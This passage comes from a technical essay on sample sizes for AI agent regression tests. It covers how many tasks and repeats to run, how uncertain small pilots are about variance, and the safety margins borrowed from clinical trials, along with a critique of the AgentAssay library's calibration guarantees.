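The ceiling of 1.34 applies to programs written in a single response at temperature 0.3, and Zhou and colleagues warn against applying it to agents that use tools or to higher temperatures. In the running example, w and σ_b² are about equal, so the ceiling is 2.0 and repeats can narrow the interval by up to 29%. Repeats help less when an agent is more consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 tasks from OSWorld, which tests agents on operating a computer. The agent fully solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times out of five, and six tasks never. Its within-task variance was about 0.008, so even unlimited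 repeats would narrow the interval around its score by only about 4%.

The ceiling is also different for paired comparisons, where it is 1 + (w₁ + w₂)/ω². In the running example that is 12, so repeats can narrow the interval by up to 71%. Even for Zhou and colleagues' median model, the ceiling would be 4.4 if the two versions' success chances correlated at 0.9, and repeats could narrow the interval by up to 52%. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from their paper that repeats are nearly useless for regression tests.

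### When neither tasks nor repeats are the bottleneck

Sometimes most of the variation comes from a higher level. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, each of the 27 trials was a lineage, meaning one harness and its two revisions, and the study compared the first and last harness on the same twenty games. Lineages play the same role here that tasks play above. With L lineages, a true variance of τ² between their changes, and a run-to-run standard deviation of σ_e for a harness's score,

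variance of the average change = (τ² + 2σ_e²/R) / L

The observed changes had a standard deviation of 11.92 points, or a variance of 142. Ten runs of one finished harness gave a run-to-run standard deviation (σ_e) of 3.99 points, so run-to-run noise accounts for about 32 of the 142. The remaining 110 or so comes from real differences between lineages. Unlimited repeats would therefore lower the detectable change only from 6.7 points to 5.9.

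This conclusion depends heavily on one harness, which the researchers chose after seeing the results. If σ_e were 8 instead of 4, run-to-run noise would explain most of the variance, and the study could detect a change of 2.1 points with unlimited repeats. The researchers also reran three lineages three times each. A large gain and a large loss both reappeared, averaging +30.8 and −16.6 points, which is some further evidence that the differences between lineages are real.

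By the study's cost figures, three more evaluations of the first and last harness in every lineage would cost about $28,000. If σ_e is about 4, these evaluations would lower the detectable change to about 6.1 points. Spending the same amount on about 41 new lineages would lower it to about 4.1 points. Neither option would show whether the revisions help on other games. Average changes across the twenty games ranged from −15 to +20 points, so a different selection could have given a different average.

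Grading the work with a language model can also limit the benefit of running more trials. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a judge may systematically favour one system over another. This preference affects every task in the same direction, so the only way to reduce it is to use more judges, rather than more tasks or attempts.

### When to add tasks and when to add repeats

If the claim covers only the tasks in the suite, the developer should add repeats, because new tasks would change what the claim covers. For a wider claim, new tasks are always at least as good as repeats per attempt, since they reduce both parts of the variance. But pairing makes the advantage small. With 2,500 attempts per version, the smallest change the developer can detect is 2.8 points using 2,500 different tasks and 3.2 points using 500 tasks with five attempts each. Without pairing, the figures are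 3.8 and 6.5.

Good agent tasks take work to write and check, and this cost can easily outweigh so small an advantage. Applying Zhou and colleagues' cost argument to a paired comparison, where each task needs R attempts by both versions, gives

R* = √( (w × c_p) / (ω² × c_g) )

if both versions have the same within-task variance w. In the running example this is 2.4 × √(c_p/c_g), so five attempts per task are already optimal when a new task costs about 4.4 attempts. If a task costs 100 attempts to create, the formula gives 24. However, a team that reuses the task in 50 comparisons should count only a fiftieth of that cost each time, which brings the optimum down to about 3.

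Suites also run out of tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes this for a sample of MMLU questions, where the choice of questions caused about 80% of the variance. Its planning method used up the available questions, then spent the remaining budget on different wordings of the prompt instead of repeating identical calls. For an agent, varying the wording makes sense if users will phrase their requests differently, but not if the prompt is part of the version under test.

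A team that doesn't know its costs can compare (w₁ + w₂)/R with ω². While the first is larger, most of the noise comes from the attempts, and more repeats on the existing tasks are worth running. In the running example, the two are equal at about 11 attempts per task. Beyond that, doubling the attempts per task would narrow the interval by at most 13%, and the money is better spent on new tasks. For a benchmark that reports each agent's score separately, the quantities to compare are w/R and σ_b². In the running example, these are equal after one attempt, so adding tasks is the better choice almost from the start.

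## What a small pilot reveals about the variance

The formulas so far take the run-to-run variance as given. A team with no history of suite runs has to estimate it first, usually from a pilot of k preliminary trials. In the running example, ten pilot runs of the suite have a standard deviation of s = 1.5 points, so by the formula, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs per version. But s is a noisy estimate of the true standard deviation σ. If the ten scores happened to land close together, σ could be well over 2 points, and nine runs would be far too few.

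### Why the pilot should not set the difference to detect

Δ is the smallest difference that would affect the decision, so the developer has to choose it rather than use the difference between the two versions' scores in a pilot. The observed difference is also very noisy. Suppose the candidate is truly 2 points better and the developer runs each version three times. The standard error of the difference is then 1.5 × √(2/3), or 1.22 points. Half of such pilots show an improvement between 1.17 and 2.83 points. The formula gives 26 runs per version for the lower figure and 5 for the higher. The other half of the pilots give answers even further from the correct 9, and in about one pilot in twenty the candidate scores lower than the current version. Boston University's *BERD Seminar on Pilot Studies* (2018) notes that a 95% interval based on pilot data will typically include both positive and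 negative effects.

The required number of trials depends on 1/Δ², which magnifies the noise in a pilot's estimate of Δ. Liu and Yamamoto (2026), in *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?*, prove that a sample size estimated from a pilot's observed effect has no finite mean, because the observed effect can be arbitrarily close to zero, where its inverse square grows too fast for the average to converge. In one of their scenarios, the true effect is an eighth of a standard deviation and a study needs about 2,000 participants. After a pilot with 100 participants, the formula would give a sample size anywhere from about 150 to 135,000 in 90% of cases. (The simulated figures in the paper are much lower, apparently because the simulation did not divide the effects by the outcome's standard deviation.) Basing sample sizes on previously observed effects is common. Of 580 political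 science studies preregistered in 2024, 84 took their expected effect from a pilot or an earlier study.

Researchers seldom see the wildest values, because they tend to calculate a sample size only after a promising pilot. Liu and Yamamoto point out that this makes the pilot data almost irrelevant. Let t be the observed difference divided by its standard error, with k pilot runs of each version. For 80% power, the formula then reduces to

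n = 7.85 × k / t²

A team that continues only when t is between 1 and 2, which is encouraging but not quite significant, knows before the pilot starts that any test it plans will be about two to eight times the pilot's size.

Limited budgets add a further bias, which Albers and Lakens (2018) call follow-up bias in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*. If researchers pursue only the pilots whose estimated sample size looks feasible, they select the pilots that overestimated the effect. For example, suppose a candidate is truly 1 point better, which takes 36 suite runs per version to detect, and the team has the budget for at most 20. After three pilot runs of each version, it goes ahead only if the sample size calculated from the observed improvement is 20 runs or fewer. This happens 39% of the time, and the average observed improvement in those pilots is 2.2 points, more than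 twice the true improvement. The resulting tests have at most 56% power, and over half have less than 30%.

Medical researchers have long warned against using pilot studies to estimate effect sizes for power calculations. *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations* (Kraemer and colleagues, 2006) predicts that teams will abandon studies worth doing and underpower the ones they pursue. *Pilot Studies*, a guidance page from NCCIH, a US government centre for health research, lists this use among the most common misuses of a pilot. A pilot can show whether the procedure works. *The role and interpretation of pilot studies in clinical research* (Leon, Davis and Kraemer, 2011) mentions recruitment, retention and assessment procedures. For an agent, a pilot can reveal crashed containers, a faulty grader and the cost of a run.

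According to Boston University, Kraemer advises taking estimates only from the pilot's control group and choosing the effect on clinical grounds. A developer can do the same by running the pilot on the current version alone, assuming the candidate will be about as noisy. A developer who doubts that can run both versions and use only their variances.

### The confidence interval for a variance

Suppose the k pilot scores come from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Each deviation (x_i − μ)/σ is then a standard normal variable. The sum of k such variables, each squared, has a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. The pilot measures deviations from its own mean instead of μ, which costs one degree of freedom, so

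(k − 1)s² / σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom

With ten runs, this quantity averages 9 and falls between 2.70 and 19.02 in 95% of pilots. If 9s²/σ² lies between those values, σ² lies between 9s²/19.02 and 9s²/2.70, or between 0.47 and 3.33 times s². In general, the 95% confidence interval is

(k − 1)s² / χ²(0.975)  to  (k − 1)s² / χ²(0.025)

where χ²(q) is the value that the chi-squared variable stays below with probability q. The table applies this to a pilot with s = 1.5 points and a 2-point difference to detect. It uses the normal formula for the number of runs, and a t-test needs about one more.

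| Pilot runs (k) | True variance as a multiple of s² | True σ (points) | Runs per version needed | Power of 9 runs if σ is at the top of its range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 to 39.5 | 0.8 to 9.4 | 3 to 349 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.36 to 8.26 | 0.9 to 4.3 | 4 to 73 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.47 to 3.33 | 1.0 to 2.7 | 5 to 30 | 34% |
| 20 | 0.58 to 2.13 | 1.1 to 2.2 | 6 to 19 | 49% |
| 30 | 0.63 to 1.81 | 1.2 to 2.0 | 6 to 16 | 56% |
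| 100 | 0.77 to 1.35 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 7 to 12 | 68% |

The intervals extend much further above s² than below it. In 95% of ten-run pilots, s² falls between 0.30 and 2.11 times the true variance, so within that range it can be too small by a factor of 3.3 but too large by a factor of only 2.1. A few scores can bunch together by luck, whereas a very large s² requires several scores from the tails of the distribution. s² underestimates the variance in 56% of ten-run pilots and 59% of five-run pilots, but it is correct on average because the overestimates are larger in absolute terms.

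The standard error of s is approximately σ/√(2(k − 1)). Fu and colleagues cite this approximation to explain why they repeated each prompt 50 times in their study of token probabilities, which reduces the standard error to about 10% of σ. For ten runs it is 24%, and for five runs 35%. Because the approximation is symmetric, it hides the main danger in small pilots, which is that σ may be much larger than s. For five runs it gives a 95% margin of error of 69% in either direction, while the exact 95% interval for σ runs from 40% below s to 187% above it.

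A team needs 86 runs to estimate a variance to within 30% with 95% probability, and about 770 to estimate it to within 10%. On the 500-task suite, 86 runs are 43,000 attempts, nearly five times as many as the 9,000 in the test that the pilot is meant to help plan.

Published standard deviations are uncertain in the same way. The twelve from Bjarnason and colleagues range from 0.7 to 1.8 points, each estimated from ten runs. If all twelve configurations had a true σ of 1.4 points, 95% of ten-run estimates would fall between about 0.75 and 2.0. Bartlett's test for unequal variances finds no significant difference among the twelve (p ≈ 0.33). The direct comparison of the two scaffolds did point to a real difference, but the configuration with the 0.7-point estimate may vary more than that figure suggests.

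These results assume normally distributed scores. Liu and Yamamoto give a formula for the variance of s² that works for any distribution and depends on how heavy its tails are. For an exponential distribution, a rough model for waiting times, the standard error of a variance estimate from ten runs is nearly twice as large as for normal scores. Suite scores average over hundreds of tasks, so they are usually close enough to normal for the table to apply.

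### What a wrong variance does to the test

A test planned with s² when the true variance is σ² has a power of roughly

power = Φ(2.80 × s/σ − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable stays below x. The formula assumes a two-sided α of 0.05 and a plan for 80% power. If the true variance is one and a half times the estimate, power falls to 63%. At twice the estimate it is 51%, and at three times, 37%.

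Underestimating the variance can do more harm than overestimating it. In the running example, if σ is at the bottom of its range, 1.0 point, nine runs per version have 98% power, though five would have been enough. If σ is at the top, 2.7 points, nine runs have only 34% power, or about 31% with a t-test. The team would then miss a real 2-point improvement about two times out of three, and would probably conclude that the candidate was no better.

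These are the ends of a 95% interval, but ordinary bad luck can also leave a test underpowered. Of pilots with ten runs, 10% lead to a test with less than 48% power. The corresponding figure is 30% for five-run pilots and 64% for 30-run pilots.

A team that also uses the pilot's s to set the threshold for reporting a change can no longer control its false-alarm rate. With s = 1.5 and nine runs per version, the threshold is 1.39 points. If σ is 2.7 points, the mean scores of two identical versions will differ by more than that 28% of the time. With a t-test, a pilot that underestimates σ lowers the power but leaves the false-alarm rate at 5%.

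### Five-seed pilots in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning faced this problem before agent developers, because each of their trials is a full training run with its own random seed. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) recommends running a pilot to estimate the standard deviations, using them to calculate the sample size, and then running the test. It applies this procedure to two variants of DDPG, an algorithm for controlling simulated robots, on the Half-Cheetah task.

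Five pilot seeds per variant gave standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and from these the calculation gave a required sample size of ten seeds each. In the ten-seed test, the standard deviations were 1,086 and 1,454. The second variant, which had looked steadier in the pilot, was now the noisier one, and its estimated variance had more than doubled. The test found a significant difference (p = 0.0037), but the plan had used the pilot's observed gap of 1,382 as the difference to detect, so the test succeeded partly by luck.

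The paper also examines how much a five-seed pilot can underestimate the true standard deviation, σ. If σ is 1, the pilot's estimate, s, averages about 0.94, and an estimate one standard deviation below that average is 0.60. Detecting a difference of 0.9 with a one-sided test and 80% power takes 17 seeds per algorithm, but a team that believed σ was 0.60 would plan only 7, which would give it about 48% power.

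This case is less typical than it sounds, because the calculation assumes that the pilots of both algorithms are equally far off. A single five-seed pilot gives an estimate of 0.60σ or less about 16% of the time, but the pooled estimate from two pilots is that low only about 6% of the time. Colas and colleagues also partly blame the tendency of s to underestimate σ on average, but that bias is only 6% with five seeds and matters much less than the spread of s.

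They advise using at least 20 seeds in the pilot and more seeds in the test than the formula requires. With 20 seeds for each of two equally noisy algorithms, the true variance lies between 0.67 and 1.66 times the pooled estimate. This range is much narrower than with five seeds, but the pilot is larger than the 17-seed test it is meant to plan. For a difference this large, the team could skip the pilot and run the test with 20 seeds per algorithm, which would give about 87% power.

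### A two-stage plan for language models

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tests how much language models' scores vary when nothing changes between runs. It covers ten reasoning strategies, such as step-by-step prompting and tree search, and 12 models on six tasks. The researchers calculated how many times to repeat each configuration in two stages.

The first stage of the paper's method finds that a t-test can detect a 5-point difference with 90% power only if the standard deviation is at most 2.1 points. This limit corresponds to about five runs per configuration, though the paper does not give the number. The second stage calculates how many runs it takes to show that a configuration is noisier than this limit. The test statistic is (n − 1)s²/2.1², where s is the sample standard deviation from n runs. If the true standard deviation σ is exactly 2.1 points, the statistic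 follows the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, so a value in the top 5% of that distribution indicates excess noise. Assuming σ is 4 points, nine runs detect the excess with 80% power.

The plan needs only nine runs because a σ of 4 points gives 3.6 times the variance at the 2.1-point limit. If σ were 3 points, the same test would need 25 runs. The plan can show that the noise is above 2.1 points, but most teams also need to know how far above so they can size a test.

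Potatmitis and colleagues chose 30 runs, more than three times the minimum, to allow more demanding analyses. In those runs, 19 combinations of a model or strategy with a task had standard deviations of at least 4 points, and 46 had standard deviations significantly above the 2.1-point limit. Thirty runs are a good number for such a study, but the true variance of each configuration could still be from 0.63 to 1.81 times its estimate.

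The paper's 95% intervals for the mean score also narrowed as runs accumulated. For strategies, the median width fell from about 5 points with three runs to 2.28 with ten and 1.70 with thirty. For models, it fell from about 5 points with three runs to 3.19 with ten and 1.85 with thirty. These intervals can look reassuringly narrow while the variance is still poorly known.

The three-run intervals are also too narrow. With normal scores, a t interval from three runs is typically more than five times as wide as one from thirty, but the intervals here were only about three times as wide. This is because the researchers used the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores, and three scores contain too little of the true spread. Colas and colleagues found the same weakness in their training runs, where a bootstrap test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate had an actual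 rate of around 10% with fewer than ten seeds. They recommend against using the test with fewer than 20 seeds.

### Pilot sizes in clinical trials

Medical statisticians have argued about the size of pilots for decades, and their rules range from 20 to 150 patients. A pilot trial usually has two treatment groups, or arms, and pools the variance from both. *Sample size of 12 per group rule of thumb* (Julious, 2005) recommends 12 patients per arm for reasons of feasibility, precision and regulation. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters* (Teare, Dimairo and colleagues, 2014) recommends 35 per arm. *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* (Whitehead, Julious and colleagues, 2015) bases the number on the standardised effect, the difference to detect divided by the standard deviation. It also lists two older rules, Browne's total of 30 patients and Sim and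 Lewis's total of at least 55.

The last column below gives the 95% range for the true variance as a multiple of the pooled estimate, assuming both arms have the same variance.

| Rule | Patients per arm | True variance as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Julious | 12 | 0.60 to 2.00 |
| Browne | 15 | 0.63 to 1.83 |
| Sim and Lewis | about 28 | 0.71 to 1.52 |
| Teare and colleagues | 35 | 0.73 to 1.44 |
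| Whitehead and colleagues, standardised effect 0.8 | 10 | 0.57 to 2.19 |
| The same, effect 0.5 | 15 | 0.63 to 1.83 |
| The same, effect 0.2 | 25 | 0.70 to 1.56 |
| The same, effect 0.1 or less | 75 | 0.81 to 1.27 |

The rules give different pilot sizes because they use different criteria. Teare and colleagues looked for the point of diminishing returns. They simulated 10,000 pilots of each size and settled on 70 patients, where adding ten more narrows the confidence interval for the standard deviation by less than 10%. This criterion doesn't depend on the size of the main trial. Whitehead and colleagues minimise the total number of patients in the pilot and main trial together. A larger pilot gives a more precise variance, which allows a smaller safety margin in the main trial, but beyond some size the pilot adds more patients than it removes from the main trial. The best pilot size therefore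 increases with the size of the main trial. It also depends on how the margin is set. With a margin based on an 80% confidence limit for the variance, earlier work found the optimum at 20 to 40 patients in total for main trials of 80 to 250, while Sim and Lewis used a 95% limit and arrived at 55 or more.

Some pilots are meant to give an early verdict on the treatment. The *CONSORT 2010 statement*, a reporting guideline for pilot trials, describes a method by Cocks and Torgerson that makes the pilot just large enough that, if the treatment has no effect, a one-sided 80% confidence interval should exclude the smallest important difference. This takes about 9% of the patients needed for a main trial with 80% power. In the running example, that would be one suite run per version, which is too few to estimate the variance.

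Within a reasonable range, the exact size of the pilot makes little difference to the total number of patients in the pilot and main trial combined. In Whitehead and colleagues' worked example, with a standardised effect of 0.25, a pilot of 24 patients leads to a main trial of 760, for a total of 784. The optimal pilot of 46 leads to a main trial of 716, which saves 22 patients overall. A pilot that is too large adds fewer patients to the total than one that is too small by the same number.

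The stepped rule is the most useful of these for agents because agents' standardised effects are often much larger than those in medicine. In the running example, two points is 1.33 standard deviations, and the main test needs only nine runs per version, or twelve for 90% power. Even the rule's smallest pilot, with 10 runs per arm, would roughly double the number of runs. Whitehead and colleagues set that minimum so that the pilot could also test procedures. A larger pilot makes sense when the difference to detect is small. Detecting half a point takes 142 runs per version, and 15 pilot runs of each add little to that. Whitehead (2016) later found that the best pilot is larger when its patients cost less than those in the main trial. Many teams already run the current version regularly, and those runs can serve as a pilot at no extra cost if the conditions have stayed the same.

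If each trial is a single pass/fail attempt, the pilot has to estimate a success rate, and Teare and colleagues recommend 60 to 100 patients per arm for this. If an agent handles 54 of 60 refund requests correctly, its true success rate is probably between 80% and 95%, so the true variance, p(1 − p), is probably between about 0.5 and 1.8 times the pilot's estimate of 0.09. A pilot with no failures would give an estimated variance of zero, which is clearly wrong, so that case needs a different method.

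### Getting a better estimate from the same runs

The table of intervals applies when the pilot produces one number per trial. A team that keeps the task-level results can estimate the variance much more precisely. In the running example, about 112 tasks change outcome between two runs. If the attempts are independent, that count has a standard deviation of only about 9, so it gives the within-task variance with a standard error of around 8%. Matching that precision would take roughly 290 suite scores. For a comparison limited to a fixed suite, two pilot runs with task-level results therefore give a better estimate of this part of the noise than a hundred suite scores alone.

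The chi-squared test from *ReasonBENCH* is well suited to checking for shared effects that the task-level estimate misses. It tests whether the observed standard deviation between runs exceeds the one predicted from the task results. With ten runs, the observed value must be at least 37% above the prediction to be significant, or about 2.06 points where the task results predict 1.5, so the test can miss smaller shared effects.

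Task-level results don't help when each trial yields only one number, as with Verma's training runs or Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight-delay task. A team can instead pool the variances of earlier versions, even if each version has only three runs, which are nearly useless on their own. Each version with k runs contributes k − 1 degrees of freedom, so ten versions with three runs each provide 20, as many as a single pilot of 21 runs. If the versions were about equally noisy, the true variance then lies between 0.59 and 2.09 times the pooled estimate.

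A pilot run under easier conditions than the test can underestimate the variance, and an interval around the estimate doesn't correct for that. Teare and colleagues cite a review of published clinical trials in which planners had underestimated the variance for 80% of outcomes, and a quarter of the trials would have needed five times as many patients. Sampling error alone would produce underestimates only a little more than half the time, so many of the plans must have used figures that were too low for other reasons. A later review found underestimates about half the time. For an agent, ten pilot runs made back to back on a quiet afternoon can vary less than runs made over two weeks on a busy service. The team should spread its pilot runs over time the way the main test's runs will be spread.

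## Safety margins for small pilots

A team can protect its test against an unlucky pilot by multiplying the calculated number of trials by a safety margin. In the running example, ten pilot runs gave s = 1.5 points, and the formula gives nine runs per version to detect a 2-point difference. The size of the margin depends on what it is supposed to guarantee. An average-power margin keeps power at the planned level on average across all the pilots the team might have run. An assured-power margin gives the test at least the planned power with a probability the team chooses, such as 80%.

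Shieh (2013), in *On using a pilot sample variance for sample size determination*, compares two safety margins in an example. An earlier study estimated a variance of 100 with 50 degrees of freedom, and the researchers want 90% power to detect a difference of 5. The ordinary formula gives 86 observations per group. Keeping 90% power on average takes 90 per group, while an 80% chance of having at least 90% power takes 103.

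Both margins follow from the same expression for the power. If the team multiplies its planned number of trials by g, the test has a power of roughly

power = Φ(2.80 × √g × s/σ − 1.96)

for a two-sided α of 0.05 and a plan for 80% power. The ratio s/σ varies from pilot to pilot. An average-power margin sets the mean of this expression, and an assured-power margin sets how often it reaches 80%.

### Keeping the planned power on average

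Without a safety margin, tests sized from ten-run pilots have 74% power on average instead of 80%. The average falls short because power levels off as it approaches 100%, so overestimating the variance adds less power than underestimating it by the same amount removes.

Julious and Owen (2006), in *Sample size calculations for clinical studies allowing for uncertainty about the variance*, proposed a correction for this. Let Z be a standard normal variable. The expression above is the probability that Z + 1.96 is less than 2.80 × √g × s/σ. Averaged over all pilots, it becomes the probability that

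(Z + 1.96) / (s/σ) < 2.80 × √g

The quantity on the left is a normal variable with mean 1.96, divided by an independent estimate of its standard deviation. It follows a noncentral t distribution, which is a t distribution shifted away from zero. For 80% average power, the right-hand side has to equal the 80th percentile of that distribution. With nine degrees of freedom the percentile is 3.08, so

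g = (3.08 / 2.80)² = 1.21

The 9 runs per version become 11, or 12 if the main comparison is a t-test.

A simpler method replaces each normal value in the sample-size formula with the t value for the pilot's degrees of freedom. For a pilot of ten runs, 1.96 becomes 2.26 and 0.84 becomes 0.88, which multiplies the sample size by 1.26, to 12 runs per version. The average power is then 81%, slightly above the 80% target, but the method needs only a standard t table.

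The correction grows with the planned power, and for a ten-run pilot it is a factor of about 1.34 at 90% power. Whitehead and colleagues checked the method by simulating 10,000 pilots, each followed by a main trial planned for 90% power. Of the margins they compared, Julious and Owen's brought the average power closest to 90%.

### Reaching the planned power with a stated probability

Many tests can be badly underpowered even when average power is adequate. With the factor of 1.21, one ten-run pilot in ten still leads to a test with less than 55% power. *On the use of a pilot sample for sample size determination* (Browne, 1995) addressed this by replacing s² in the formula with an upper confidence limit for the variance. In Browne's simulations, an 80% limit gave at least the planned power in at least 80% of cases.

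The planned test is large enough whenever g × s² is at least as large as the true variance σ². This happens with probability A if

g = (k − 1) / χ²(1 − A)

where χ² has k − 1 degrees of freedom, as in the confidence interval for the variance. For ten runs and A = 80%, χ²(0.2) is 5.38, so the factor is 9/5.38, or 1.67.

Kieser and Wassmer (1996) explained Browne's results analytically in *On the use of the upper confidence limit for the variance*. Shieh later computed the probabilities exactly and found them within 0.6 percentage points of the target in every case examined. The factor depends only on the chosen probability and the pilot's degrees of freedom, so the same table works for any difference to be detected. The average-power column assumes that the experiment is planned for 80% power.

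| Pilot runs (k) | Average power | 80% assurance | 90% assurance | 95% assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.54 | 4.48 | 9.49 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 1.55 | 2.43 | 3.76 | 5.63 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.67 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| 20 | 1.09 | 1.39 | 1.63 | 1.88 |
| 30 | 1.06 | 1.29 | 1.47 | 1.64 |

A three-run pilot is nearly useless for this purpose. A team that wants 95% assurance would have to multiply its test by almost 20.

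The next table applies the factors for ten runs to the running example. It uses the normal formula, but a t-test needs about one more run per version. The last column shows the results if the true standard deviation is 2.7 points, the top of its 95% range.

| Margin | Factor | Runs per version | Average power | Share of pilots that lead to at least 80% power | Power if σ is 2.7 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
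| None | 1.00 | 9 | 74% | 44% | 34% |
| Average power | 1.21 | 11 | 80% | 59% | 40% |
| Average power, simpler method | 1.26 | 12 | 81% | 62% | 43% |
| 80% assurance | 1.67 | 15 | 89% | 80% | 52% |
| 90% assurance | 2.16 | 20 | 93% | 90% | 64% |
| 95% assurance | 2.71 | 24 | 96% | 95% | 72% |

Even 24 runs per version give less than 80% power in the last column, because the variance there exceeds the estimate by more than a 95% margin covers.

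### Which margin is worth its cost

Assurance counts any test below the planned power as a failure, whether its power is 79% or 30%. This can make a margin look more necessary than it is. Shieh recommends an assurance adjustment even when the variance estimate has 500 degrees of freedom, because without one the chance of reaching the planned power is still only about half. But with that much data, a variance estimate one standard error too low reduces the power only from 90% to about 88%. Shieh's other recommendation, to stop correcting the average power above about 100 degrees of freedom, is a better guide to when the problem is negligible.

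The right safety margin depends on how many tests will use the same estimate of σ. If a team runs a new pilot before each test, high and low estimates average out, and the average power determines how many regressions the team catches. If a team measures σ once and uses it to size every release test for a year, a low estimate reduces the power of all of them, which is a good reason to run the extra trials needed for 80% or 90% assurance.

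The extra runs are not wasted when the pilot happens to be right. If σ really is 1.5 points, 15 runs per version have about 95% power instead of 80%. The cost of a margin can therefore be weighed against the regressions it catches. Suppose one candidate in ten is truly 2 points worse than the current version, and an attempt costs 10 cents, so that running the 500-task suite once on each version costs $100. The table then implies the following costs for each additional regression caught:

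| Step | Extra runs per version | Extra regressions caught per 100 real ones | Cost per additional regression caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin to average power | 1.8 | 6 | $30,000 |
| Average power to 80% assurance | 4.1 | 9 | $48,000 |
| 80% to 90% assurance | 4.3 | 5 | $90,000 |
| 90% to 95% assurance | 4.8 | 3 | $170,000 |

These figures scale with the price of an attempt and how rare regressions are. A 2-point drop in a coding assistant with a few hundred users may not justify even the first step, while the same drop in a product with millions of users could justify all four. For most teams with a ten-run pilot, 80% assurance seems a sensible default. Whitehead and colleagues note that Browne also recommended this level.

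### Making the margin smaller

A larger pilot needs a smaller margin, but the extra pilot runs are worthwhile only if the main test is large. In the running example, with 80% assurance, going from 10 to 20 pilot runs lowers the requirement from 15 runs per version to 13. The ten extra pilot runs save only four runs across the two versions. For a half-point difference, they lower the requirement from 237 runs per version to 196, which saves 82.

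The best pilot size also depends on the margin. For a clinical trial with a standardised effect of 0.2 and 80% power, Whitehead and colleagues calculated the pilot size that minimises the total number of patients in the pilot and main trial. With the average-power margin, the pilot has 20 patients per arm and the main trial has 412. These numbers rise to 39 and 457 with 80% assurance, and to 61 and 493 with 95% assurance.

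Better use of existing data can shrink the margin without extra runs. Pooling three runs from each of ten earlier versions lowers the factor for 80% assurance to 1.37. Results for individual tasks help even more when the comparison covers only a fixed suite. Two suite runs with task-level results estimate the within-task variance with a standard error of about 8%, so the factor for 80% assurance is only about 1.07. The running example then needs 10 runs per version instead of 15 for 80% assurance, and 11 instead of 24 for 95%. This smaller margin doesn't account for conditions that shift the results of whole suite runs, such as server load.

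### AgentAssay's calibration algorithm

Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* (2026), an open-source Python library for regression testing, applies a pilot and a safety margin to agents. It comes with theorems about its error rates. According to its documentation, 5 to 10 calibration runs are enough to compute the "exact minimum number of trials" for a chosen confidence level. A trial is one attempt at one scenario, such as routing a support ticket.

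The library summarises what the agent did in each attempt as a "behavioral fingerprint" of 14 numbers. These cover which tools the agent used, how many steps it took, how long its output was, whether it recovered from errors and how much the attempt cost. The library compares two versions using Hotelling's T², a generalisation of the t-test that compares several averages at once. Fingerprints can reveal a change in behaviour even when both versions pass every time.

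The calibration algorithm has these steps:

1. Run the agent k times on the scenario and compute a fingerprint for each attempt.
2. Compute the total variance of the fingerprints, V, by adding up the variances of all the numbers in them.
3. Find the effective dimension d, the number of independent directions that account for at least 95% of this variance.
4. Calculate n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × V / D² + (d + 1)/2 and round up. D is the smallest change to detect, expressed as a Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change relative to the natural variation between attempts.
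5. If n is less than k + 5, raise it to k + 5.
6. Multiply n by the safety margin 1 + √(2/k) and round up.

The margin in the last step raises the variance estimate by about one standard error. For normally distributed data, that standard error is √(2/(k − 1)) times the true variance, or roughly √(2/k) times. With ten calibration runs (k = 10), the margin multiplies the estimate by 1.45, which is between the average-power margin and the margin for 80% assurance.

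For a single normally distributed measurement, multiplying s² by this factor gives at least the true variance in about 72% of ten-run pilots. In the running example, it would give 13 runs per version and an average power of 85%, which is reasonable. Coverage falls to 65% for five-run pilots and 58% for three-run pilots because the distribution of s² becomes more skewed, so a margin of one standard error protects less. A chi-squared limit adjusts for this and is no harder to compute.

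### Errors in the guarantees

Ten calibration runs have about a 48% chance of estimating the variance to within 30% of its true value, and reaching 95% takes 86 runs. The theorem behind the algorithm states that ten or more runs give at least a 95% chance. Bhardwaj also gives a 95% interval for the true variance of 0.51 to 2.30 times the estimate, but the chi-squared formula printed beside it gives 0.47 to 3.33. The true variance exceeds 2.30 times the estimate in about 8% of ten-run pilots, not the 2.5% that the theorem assumes.

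The theorem then concludes that a low variance estimate raises the false-alarm rate to at most 1.5 times α, and the rate of missed changes to at most 1.5 times β. Neither limit describes what happens. Hotelling's test, like a t-test, estimates the noise from the data it compares, so a bad pilot lowers its power and leaves the false-alarm rate unchanged. For a one-sided comparison of a single measurement, with α = 0.05 and a plan for 90% power, a true variance of 2.3 times the estimate lowers the power to

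Φ(2.93/√2.3 − 1.645) = 61%

The test then misses 39% of real changes instead of the planned 10%. With the safety margin, it would still miss about 25%.

A more basic problem is that the sample-size formula accounts for the variance twice. For a single measurement, the Mahalanobis distance D is the difference divided by the standard deviation, Δ/σ. The required number of trials is proportional to σ²/Δ², which equals 1/D². Once the team has chosen D, the number of trials should not depend separately on the variance, but the algorithm multiplies by it again.

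Bhardwaj's worked example, with a total variance of 0.05, a distance of 0.5 and an effective dimension of 5, gives a sample size of five trials. But detecting a shift of half a standard deviation in a single measurement takes 69 trials per version at the same error rates. A fingerprint of several numbers generally needs more, because the test also has to allow for noise in the other numbers.

If D is instead a plain distance between fingerprints, dividing the variance by D² makes sense, but the total variance then depends on the units, since the fingerprint combines tokens, steps and dollars. The theorem assumes that every component lies between 0 and 1, which would cap the total variance of 14 components at 3.5. But the library classifies an agent as "volatile" only when its total variance reaches 5.0.

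### How the minimum sets the answer

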